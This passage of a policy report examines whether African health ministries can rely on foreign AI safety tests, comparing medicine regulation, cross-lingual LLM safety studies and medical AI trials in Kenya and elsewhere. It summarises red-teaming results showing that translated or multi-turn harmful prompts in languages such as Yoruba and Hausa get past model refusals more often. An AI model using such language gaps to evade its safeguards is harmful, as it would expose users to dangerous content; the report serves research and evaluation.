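A parallel scheme covers diagnostic tests such as those for HIV. WHO reports that by late 2025, 41 national regulators had joined it and countries had registered 38 products, taking 71 days on average. That speed addresses much of the concern about delay.

The national regulator's work continues after approval. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists tasks that the regulator can't leave to other authorities, including watching for harmful effects, checking what is on the market and supervising local distribution. A European inspector who has approved a malaria drug won't notice that a shop in Kisumu is selling fake tablets under the same name. For an AI chatbot, the equivalent tasks would include collecting complaints, checking which version clinics are using and finding out what happened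 to patients who followed its advice.

### Which African regulators could do this?

WHO rates national medicines regulators at one of four maturity levels. Sathguru's *Regulatory Spotlight* describes level 1 as having some elements of regulation, level 2 as an evolving system, level 3 as a stable system that works well, and level 4 as an advanced system that keeps improving. The assessment uses more than 250 indicators, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*.

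Only one African regulator had reached level 3 in 2018, and eight had by 2025, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. Ethiopia became the ninth in October 2025. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). Zimbabwe, one of the ten, has since reached level 4. Rwanda, where Horizon 1000 is starting, is also one of the ten, but Kenya is not.

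So fewer than a fifth of African countries have a medicines regulator that WHO considers stable and well functioning. The others can still use foreign assessments, and probably save more by doing so, but they are also less able to do the local work that reliance leaves to them. A good rating doesn't show that a regulator can assess software, either. South Africa's level 3 status is for vaccines, as SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026) makes clear. (SAHPRA is the country's health products regulator.)

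Small countries can share the work of testing. Several southern African regulators already assess medicines together through a scheme called ZAZIBONA. The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body based in Kigali, is meant to coordinate joint reviews and inspections across the continent, while national regulators still decide what may be sold in their countries. African leaders adopted its treaty in 2019, the treaty took effect in 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. An African agency for AI might also take six years to set up, even with strong political support, and AI models change a good deal in that time.

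### How far AI resembles a medicine

The comparison is easiest to judge by setting the conditions that make reliance work for a medicine against the Kenyan health ministry's chatbot.

| Condition | Medicine | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has assessed the finished product | A regulator or WHO has approved it | An institute may have tested only the underlying model |
| The assessor can get the evidence | The company must supply it to win approval | Most institutes depend on the developer's consent |
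| The relying country can read the evidence | WHO shares full reports if the manufacturer agrees | The ministry may see only a published summary |
| The product stays the same | The manufacturer has to report important changes | The company can change the model or its instructions overnight |
| People use it in the same way | The illness and dose are usually the same | The language, users and clinics differ |

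A contract could reduce the serious problem of frequent updates. The ministry could buy access to one fixed version of the model and require a month's notice before any change. The company's standing instructions and medical documents would have to stay fixed too. Under those terms, a foreign test would at least apply to the model that Kenyans were using.

Medical devices are a closer comparison than pills, because regulators already count some software as a device and review changes to it. But software falls under IMDRF's definition only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A company that sells a chatbot as a source of general health information might therefore avoid review abroad, leaving the ministry with no foreign approval to rely on.

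The difference in legal duties is harder to fix. A medicines regulator can refuse approval if a company withholds trial data. AI safety institutes don't approve models, and they get access to them mostly through voluntary arrangements with the developers, as Orembo points out. A ministry therefore has no approval decision from an institute to recognise. It can still give weight to an institute's findings, since WHO's definition of reliance also allows for "any other authoritative information", but these may be of limited use if the report doesn't link scores to named models, as in the February 2025 joint test.

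Even a regulator with strong legal powers can rely too much on a manufacturer. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board, 32 of them Kenyans. Most countries had accepted the aircraft because the United States had certified it. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about a change to the flight-control software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the crash, two days before the United States did.

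That case supports reliance in one respect, since the Ethiopian or Kenyan authorities probably would not have found the fault by repeating the certification. But it also shows why a country that relies on tests done elsewhere needs the power and confidence to act on its own when something goes wrong. AI developers do most of their own safety testing, so a government that relies on an institute's report should find out how much of the evidence came from the developer.

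Reliance also requires the product and its use to match what was tested elsewhere. Singapore offers a shorter review for medical devices that a regulator it trusts has already approved, but IMDRF notes that the intended use must be essentially the same. Singapore can still ask for more information and makes the final decision itself. The Kenyan chatbot would probably fail the intended-use condition if the earlier tests had covered its use by English-speaking nurses in London, because mothers in Kenya would be using it in Kiswahili without a nurse present.

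Medicines can have a similar problem. Britain approved Lapdap, a malaria drug intended for Africa, in 2003. Its maker withdrew it in 2008 after larger trials in Africa showed that the treatment could cause dangerous anaemia in people with an inherited enzyme deficiency that is common there. British regulators had assessed the drug competently and with African patients in mind, but it took more evidence from Africa to show how serious the risk was.

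Orembo also objects that Guterres assumes countries already agree on what safety means. If they don't, shared tests could spread the same omissions everywhere.

I think the comparison with medicines gives good support to relying on foreign tests for dangers that depend mainly on the model, such as help with weapons, but much weaker support to relying on them for a Kiswahili health chatbot. Even where the case is strong, reliance requires a national authority that can read a technical report, notice when it doesn't apply and withdraw a product. Most African states would need to build up this capacity before they could rely on foreign AI tests the way WHO recommends for medicines.

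### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the factual question of whether foreign test results hold in African countries. If a model that is safe in English is about as safe in Kiswahili or Hausa, and a tool that helps patients in London also helps them in Kisumu, African governments can use foreign results for most purposes. If performance drops sharply, they will need local validation, which means testing the system with data and users from the place where people will use it.

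What developers test before releasing a model also matters, because government institutes examine only some models and few finished services. If a developer had thoroughly tested medical advice in Kiswahili and published enough detail for others to check, the Kenyan ministry would have much less to do. But the ministry would have little to rely on if the developer had tested mainly in English and for other dangers.

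Finally, foreign tests have to be compared with what African bodies could realistically do instead. A medicines regulator, a university or a shared regional institute might judge a local service better than a distant laboratory, provided it had the staff, the access and the legal power to act on its findings. Where no such body exists, an imperfect foreign test may be the best evidence a ministry can get.

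## Does safety in English carry over to African languages?

Developers train most language models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harm. If a model refuses as reliably in Kiswahili or Yoruba as in English, African governments can use English test results for this kind of danger. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best commercial models are only a little less safe in widely spoken African languages than in English, while many small or cheap models are much less safe. But some of the figures are hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can appear to have handled it safely.

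### Why safety might not carry over

A language model learns in two main stages. It first learns to predict text from a large collection, mostly web pages, and picks up some ability in every language that appears there. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, and much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. Faruna (2026) points out in *LSR* that most of the raters and their data come from English-speaking settings. A model could therefore learn enough Hausa in the first stage to explain how to commit a crime, without learning in the second to refuse to do so in Hausa.

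African languages are scarce both in the text used to train models and in the data used for safety training and testing. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili, according to Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. For *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets, judging each dataset's Hausa, Swahili and French parts separately. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A health ministry should worry about the self-harm gap because a health chatbot will sooner or later get a message from someone thinking of suicide.

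There is some evidence of what goes wrong inside a model. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful English prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a "refusal direction", which tends to be active when the model refuses. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of this direction survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

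retained share = (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>other</sub>) ÷ (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>English</sub> is the refusal direction, *r*<sub>other</sub> is the same subtraction done with prompts in the other language, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The share is 100% if harmful prompts in the other language push the model as far towards refusal as English ones do, and 0% if they don't push it that way at all.

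The main results cover three open-weight models, from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. With directly translated prompts, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and below zero in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%, and native speakers who read the replies also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. In one case, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in correct, coherent Swahili, so it had understood the request but didn't refuse.

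These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Oppong and colleagues note that developers don't explicitly train models of this size for safety in African languages. Larger models may behave differently. The method shows only a correlation, and it may work badly in Amharic because the models split Amharic words into many small pieces.

### When incomprehension looks like safety

Most studies report either the *refusal rate*, which is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, or the *attack success rate*, which is the share that get a harmful answer. In English the two usually add up to nearly 100%, but in a language in which the model performs poorly, many replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers because they are garbled, off topic or repeat the question.

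Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts in Yoruba. It refuses 60, gives garbled replies to 30 and gives harmful answers to 10. A researcher who counts only harmful answers will report that the model is 90% safe, and one who counts refusals will report 60%. Neither figure reveals what the model would have done with the other 30 prompts if it had understood them. If the next version understands Yoruba perfectly, several things could happen:

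| What the new version does with those 30 prompts | Total refused | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses them all | 90 | 10 |
| Refuses them as often as the other 70 | 86 | 14 |
| Answers them all | 60 | 40 |

A model that improves at Yoruba could thus give the same number of harmful answers or four times as many. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded such a change in Amharic on 343 harmful prompts about African situations. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, off-target replies fell from 50% to 27%, while refusals rose from 37% to 54% and harmful answers from 13% to 18%. About three-quarters of the fall in off-target replies was offset by more refusals and about a quarter by more harmful answers. The same split in the Yoruba example would give 83 refusals and 17 harmful answers.

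*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of false safety. The researchers gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and an AI judge counted all 500 replies as refusals. But the judge also rated 96% of them as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt. Training on 10,000 Hausa examples raised the share of replies in at least passable Hausa from 4% to 45%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 9.6% to 24.5%. The refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed at 100% throughout, so it reflected neither change.

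Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* by asking native speakers to grade comprehension separately. They gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, then graded a sample of about 120 replies per model in each language.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin |
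|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 55% | 92% | 12% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 1% | 72% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 0% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 0% | 28% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% |

Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts, so the low rate doesn't show that it is safe. In Pidgin, which shares many words with English, it understood 87% and gave harmful answers to 28%, twice its English rate. GPT-4o Mini had the most worrying result in Yoruba because it understood most of the prompts and refused almost none.

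The comprehension grades imply that GPT-4o Mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, which can't be right. The graders probably marked many of its refusals as failures to understand. That can't explain the 8% for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, however, because that model refused nothing.

Some studies make the opposite mistake and count a model's failure to understand a prompt as a harmful reply. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful Yoruba prompts. Native speakers in the Anyanwu study judged only 11% of the same model's Yoruba replies harmful. The two studies used different prompts, but much of the gap probably comes from the grading. In the 2025 study, another model graded English translations of the replies, and it may have counted irrelevant replies as compliance because they weren't refusals.

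Faruna's own test has a similar weakness. In it, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, worded the English ones differently, and detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't". A refusal in Igbo could have counted as compliance, so these figures deserve little weight.

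### What the largest recent tests found

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to less than 1% of harmful prompts in English, and that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) reports that another team got GPT-4 to answer 79% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages. That figure combined several languages, so the rate in any one of them was lower.

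These findings are out of date, though people still cite them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, states that English safety training doesn't carry over reliably and supports this with the 2023 work on GPT-4. Onuoha and colleagues describe a 2026 replication by Marx and Dunaiski, in which newer commercial models mostly withstood single translated prompts. In longer conversations designed to elicit harm, 42% to 71% of replies were still harmful, depending on the model and language. Patients rarely send a chatbot just one message, so a ministry should test whole conversations too.

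TukaBench is the broadest test of commercial models. Its prompts include human translations of standard English prompts, versions adapted to African settings, and new prompts by Nigerian writers. An AI model, GPT-4.1, classified each reply as harmful, a refusal or off target. The figures below for African languages are averages over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful: English → African | Refused: English → African | Off target: English → African |
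|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 79.9% | 8.4% → 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% → 10.8% | 83.2% → 63.4% | 7.3% → 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% → 11.6% | 78.7% → 78.1% | 3.4% → 10.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% → 18.5% | 83.0% → 61.1% | 5.6% → 20.4% |
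| Average of all models | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |

Ten of the sixteen models gave harmful answers more often in the African languages than in English, and six gave them less often. Fourteen models refused less often. On average, most of the lost refusals became off-target replies rather than harmful answers. But a model can give an off-target reply even when it understands the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 22% of its replies even in English, probably because it often avoided a request without openly refusing.

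The averages also combine languages with very different results. On the 100 standard prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. GPT-5.2's rates were 1%, 0% and 8%. Claude Opus 4.8's were 2%, 1% and 7%.

The setting of a prompt matters as well as its language. When the testers adapted the standard prompts to African places and institutions, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 11% in Swahili and from 1% to 7% in English, so most of the increase in Swahili had little to do with the language.

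The true rates of harm may be higher than the table suggests. Three native speakers of each language graded 1,500 replies from five models, and the AI judge agreed with their majority verdict only 65% of the time. Agreement was 80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges agreed with the native speakers 68% and 70% of the time overall. The native speakers considered 26% of GPT-5.2's replies harmful, compared with 9% in the table, but they graded replies to only 50 prompts, which may have been harder than average. Akinode and colleagues publish no matching human grades for English, so we can't tell whether the gap between English and African languages is also larger than it appears.

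The human grades do show that a model can understand a language and still give harmful answers in it. In both Hausa and Swahili, only about 10% of replies were off target, but the models gave harmful answers to 48% of the Hausa prompts and 29% of the Swahili ones.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models in ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. It used about 1,000 prompts per language, half harmful and half harmless, along with English versions. Grok 3 generated the prompts, and native speakers checked them. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave each model scores from 0 to 100 for its handling of risk and the quality of its language.

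| Model | Safety: English → African | Language quality: English → African |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 → 96.7 | 99.0 → 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 → 82.7 | 93.3 → 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 → 68.5 | 73.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 → 32.2 | 74.1 → 8.4 |

These are quality scores, so a score of 96.7 doesn't mean that 96.7% of the replies were safe. OpenAI made both the judge and the top-scoring model, so the judge may score that model too highly. This possible bias matters less when comparing one model's scores in English and Hausa. Models whose language got much worse also had the largest drops in safety. Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for replies that fail to help with a harmful request only because they are too poor to be useful.

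AfriGuard also covers guardrail models, which are separate programs that sort prompts into safe and unsafe. A chatbot company might use one to filter prompts before they reach its main model. Nearly half of the guardrail models tested scored 53% or less in the African languages on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. A better filter may be fairly cheap to build. Azime and colleagues trained one with only 270 million parameters that performed about as well as some models up to 30 times its size.

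### Evidence against a simple decline

In their HausaSafety test, Said and Sani found no general drop in safety from English to Hausa. They wrote 60 harmful requests set in West Africa, each in four English and four Hausa versions, and collected 1,440 replies from three leading models of late 2025.

| Model | Safe replies in English | Safe replies in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
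| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.1% | 44.6% |

All the rates are low, partly because some versions of the prompts were deliberately hard to refuse. GPT-5.1 did clearly worse in Hausa. Claude's improvement in Hausa is only 18 replies out of 240 and could be chance, especially as the 240 prompts are variants of only 60 requests. Said and Sani think Claude refused more often in Hausa because it was less certain, but they didn't measure comprehension. The paper's figures for GPT-5.1 are also inconsistent, because it counts 18 cases that were safe in English but unsafe in Hausa, while a fall of 14.6 percentage points requires at least 35.

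*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, provides stronger contrary evidence. It covers 1.9 million replies in ten languages, of which Swahili was the only African one. Of the 61 configurations tested, each a model with particular settings, 22 failed most often in English, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

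Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether incomprehension explained Grok's better results outside English. Only 2.2% of replies showed incomprehension, and after correcting for it, they found that Grok still failed 6 to 9 percentage points more often in English than in any low-resource language. However, the check relied on an AI judge, and the human graders used Google Translate to read Swahili replies. The difference hardly matters for DeepSeek, because its overall failure rate was about 3%.

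Models often perform worse in African languages, but not always. In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused less often in Yoruba than in English (55% against 69%), but its harmful answers didn't increase and it understood 92% of the prompts. The Kiswahili results in the joint test of July 2025 weren't unusually bad either.

A lower refusal rate can even be an improvement. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as women or refugees, in English and Swahili. The sentences were harmless, but GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. Stereotypes were about equally common in both languages. They appeared in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones, and in 37.9% and 38.0% of Gemini's.

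On race, however, GPT-5.2's stereotype rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Refusals in English may explain much of the increase. The published statistics imply about 600 race prompts per language, and GPT-5.2 refused 104 of the English ones. If the AI judge counted those refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English sentences GPT-5.2 completed was about 47%, which would make the gap 4 points instead of 12.

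### Which results still apply

The studies cover models from several generations, and safety has improved quickly. In TukaBench, harmful answers in African languages fell from 23.5% for GPT-4o to 9.3% for GPT-5.2, while refusals rose from 60.7% to 83.1%. Results for GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini or Aya 101 are therefore a poor guide to the safety of today's leading models. The most useful figures for commercial services are those for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they don't cover the models the main developers released in late 2026.

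Results for small models can stay relevant longer because people keep using free models that run on their own computers. This complicates the case for open-weight models, even though they give testers more freedom. In AfriGuard, the recent open-weight model Gemma 4 31B scored 19 points lower on safety outside English, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored two points lower. A company that wants a cheap health chatbot might also choose a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 over a larger Claude model, and a good English score would then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in Yoruba.

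Safety depends as much on the language as on the model. Models usually did better in Swahili than in the other African languages, which is encouraging for Kenya's health ministry. But many Kenyans speak Kikuyu or Dholuo at home, and none of these studies includes results for either. Akinode and colleagues left out the languages with the fewest resources because reliable graders would have been too hard to recruit, and they expect models to do worse in those languages.

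### A test that would settle the question

A good test would compare about six current models, including the cheap ones that companies put into services, in English and in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu. AfriGuard already has suitable prompts in all five African languages. The testers should also write some new ones, because developers may have trained their models on the published set. GSMA's African safety benchmark could supply more prompts in some of the languages.

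For each language, the test needs about 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. If the true rate of harmful answers were 5% in English and 10% in Hausa, a test of that size would detect the difference about 85% of the time, but it would usually miss a difference between 5% and 7%. The testers should also repeat some prompts, because Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models answer less consistently in low-resource languages.

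Two native speakers should grade each reply without knowing which model wrote it. They would mark it as a clear refusal, a safe and relevant answer, a harmful answer, or an irrelevant or garbled one. People should grade the English replies the same way, which TukaBench didn't do.

With an English version of every prompt, the six models would produce 60,000 replies. At the wages and prices assumed earlier, grading would cost $90,000 and model fees at most $24,000. The total, at most $114,000, is less than the estimated cost of a year's testing in five languages.

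The replies to harmless prompts would show whether a model that rarely gives harmful answers in Hausa is safe or just doesn't understand the language. If it understands nearly all of these prompts, its safety carries over if it gives harmful answers about as rarely as in English, but not if it gives them more often. If it fails to understand many of them, its safety in Hausa remains unknown, and it isn't ready for use in that language.

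For a health chatbot, harmless prompts may matter more than harmful ones. If a mother asks about her child's fever, a refusal or an irrelevant reply could delay treatment. On TukaBench's harmless prompts, GPT-5.2's replies were off target 12% of the time in both English and Swahili, but 24% in Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.8's were off target 16% of the time in English, 26% in Swahili and 39% in Yoruba.

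## Do results carry over to African clinics and populations?

A medical AI system can do worse in a new country even when language isn't a problem. The evidence from African clinics is mixed but fairly encouraging. Some systems lose accuracy when used in a new place, and a modest amount of local data can reveal the loss and sometimes repair it. Finding out whether an accurate system makes patients healthier is much harder, and a large trial in Nairobi found no clear benefit.

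### Why accuracy changes

A model that reads medical images learns from pictures made by particular machines, and an older scanner may produce blurrier ones. Patients may also be younger than those in the training data, arrive later in an illness or have several diseases at once. *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (Gitau, 2025), a law dissertation at Strathmore University, also lists genetic differences and the use of traditional medicines, which can react badly with prescribed drugs.

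Written records cause subtler problems. For *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, Wanyama, Kiptinness and colleagues had doctors review 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used an AI assistant in 2024. The assistant made something up in 3.4% of them, most often by getting an acronym's expansion or a drug's name wrong. Treatment guidelines also vary between countries, but the assistant's advice agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time.

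Disease rates matter even if the software performs as well as before. A test's accuracy includes its *sensitivity*, the share of ill people it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose three countries each use a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people.

| Share of people who are ill | Ill people flagged | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
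|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 999 | 99% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 92% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |

When the disease is rare, nearly every alarm is false, and a poor country may waste scarce follow-up tests on healthy people. As the disease becomes more common, alarms become more reliable but clean results become less so. If 1% of the people tested have the disease, about one in 890 of those the system clears is ill, compared with one in 82 if 10% have it.

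With *p* as the share of people who are ill, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A health ministry that knows its own disease rate can use results from a foreign test of an AI system to quickly calculate how often the system's positive and negative results would be correct locally. But the calculation is right only if the system's sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the foreign test, and checking that requires testing the system on local patients.

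### Ultrasound in five countries

In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) studied a model that recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, such as the head or the thigh bone. Clinicians need the right view before they can measure the fetus or look for abnormalities. The researchers trained the model on images from 1,792 patients in Spain, then tested it on images from Denmark and from Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda, with 25 patients in each African country.

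They scored the model by AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfectly separating one kind of image from the rest. With enough Spanish training images, the model scored above 95% in Denmark. Its results in Africa were lower and less consistent, except in Algeria, where it reached 97.9%. The Algerian clinics followed a similar procedure to the Spanish ones and used a scanner from the same manufacturer as most of them. This suggests that differences in equipment and technique explain more of the drop elsewhere than differences in patients' bodies.

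The remedy needed little local data or computing power. The researchers kept most of the Spanish model fixed, retrained only its last four layers on local images, and ran the whole study on a gaming graphics card. Performance peaked with images from about four to six local patients, and the adapted model scored over 98% in every country. In Malawi it reached 99.2%, compared with 93.3% for a model trained only on Malawian images.

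These scores are less certain than they look. The researchers kept half the patients for testing, so each country's result comes from about a dozen people. The African images also included none of the less common views that clinicians see during a scan, which made the task easier. The model only identifies which view an image shows, so the study didn't test whether AI can spot a sick fetus in Malawi.

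A hospital also can't have a model retrained unless the supplier does it or hands over the parameters. An alternative is to train on local data from the start. *Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* describes models trained on 172,293 images from Moroccan clinics, together with public datasets. On 172 pregnant people at four Moroccan centres, the models' measurements differed from practitioners' by less than expert sonographers' measurements typically differ from one another.

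### Tuberculosis and the choice of threshold

Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis needs local adjustment, though usually not retraining. It gives each X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and a health programme decides how high the score must be before someone gets a sputum test. Since 2021, WHO has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. WHO advises programmes to set the threshold using their own data, because the same score can mean different things in different products or versions of the same product.

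In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis in rural South Africa* (2021), Fehr and colleagues used CAD4TB, a Dutch product, to screen 9,914 people in an area with high rates of HIV. After a pilot, they chose a low threshold of 25 to miss few cases. They confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people, of whom 78 had no symptoms and got a sputum test only because of the software. A radiologist had judged the X-rays of 19 of the 99 normal.

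Version 5 of the software found as many cases as the radiologist but raised more false alarms, while version 6 matched the radiologist on both. Neither comparison can be used to estimate how many cases were missed altogether, because people with no symptoms and a score below 25 didn't get a sputum test.

The choice of product also matters. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey in South Africa* (2024), Qin and colleagues compared twelve products on the X-rays of 774 people, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The best had an AUC of about 90%, and some fell below 80%. The products generally did worst on older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. Fehr and colleagues had found that HIV made no difference to CAD4TB's performance, so a buyer can't assume one product's strengths apply to another.

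The disease rate determines what a threshold costs. WHO's target for this kind of test is a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. Suppose a product just meets it, and each sputum test costs $8:

| Who gets an X-ray | Share with tuberculosis | Sputum tests per 10,000 people | Cases found | Cost of sputum tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a district | 1% | 3,060 | 90 | $272 |
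| Clinic patients with a cough | 10% | 3,600 | 900 | $32 |

A programme that screens whole villages might reasonably raise the threshold and accept a few more missed cases, while a clinic might keep it low. A foreign laboratory can't make that choice well, because the right threshold depends on how many people are ill and how many tests the country can afford.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

The strongest African evidence on language models in medicine comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship but are not doctors. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must look at a red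 alert before continuing. The model was imported, but Penda wrote its instructions and included Kenyan guidelines.

Two studies in 2025 compared officers who had the tool with colleagues who didn't. Chance decided who got it in both.

| | Quality study, January–April | Trial, April–July |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 officers, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 officers, 16 clinics |
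| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in a sample of visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| OpenAI's part in the study | Helped analyse and report it | None |

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. Seven of its eighteen authors worked for OpenAI, which also selected the 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the records. The doctors didn't know which officers had used the tool, so OpenAI's involvement had less scope to bias their ratings. But they often disagreed, and pairs of doctors agreed on whether a record contained an error at all only somewhat more often than by chance.

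The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 50% with the tool, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. By the standard of the doctors who rated the records, half the patients still got flawed treatment. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed larger falls in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%, so a study that relied on AI judges would have made the tool look better.

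In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

The study also shows that a good model does not guarantee a useful service. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be due to chance. The tool sometimes recommended tests the clinics didn't have, slow responses left officers without timely advice, and many officers ignored the red alerts. Laboratory tests of GPT-4o could not have found these problems. After Penda changed the instructions, made the software faster and coached its staff, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

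### What the trial found

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

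Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the other. After adjusting for clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

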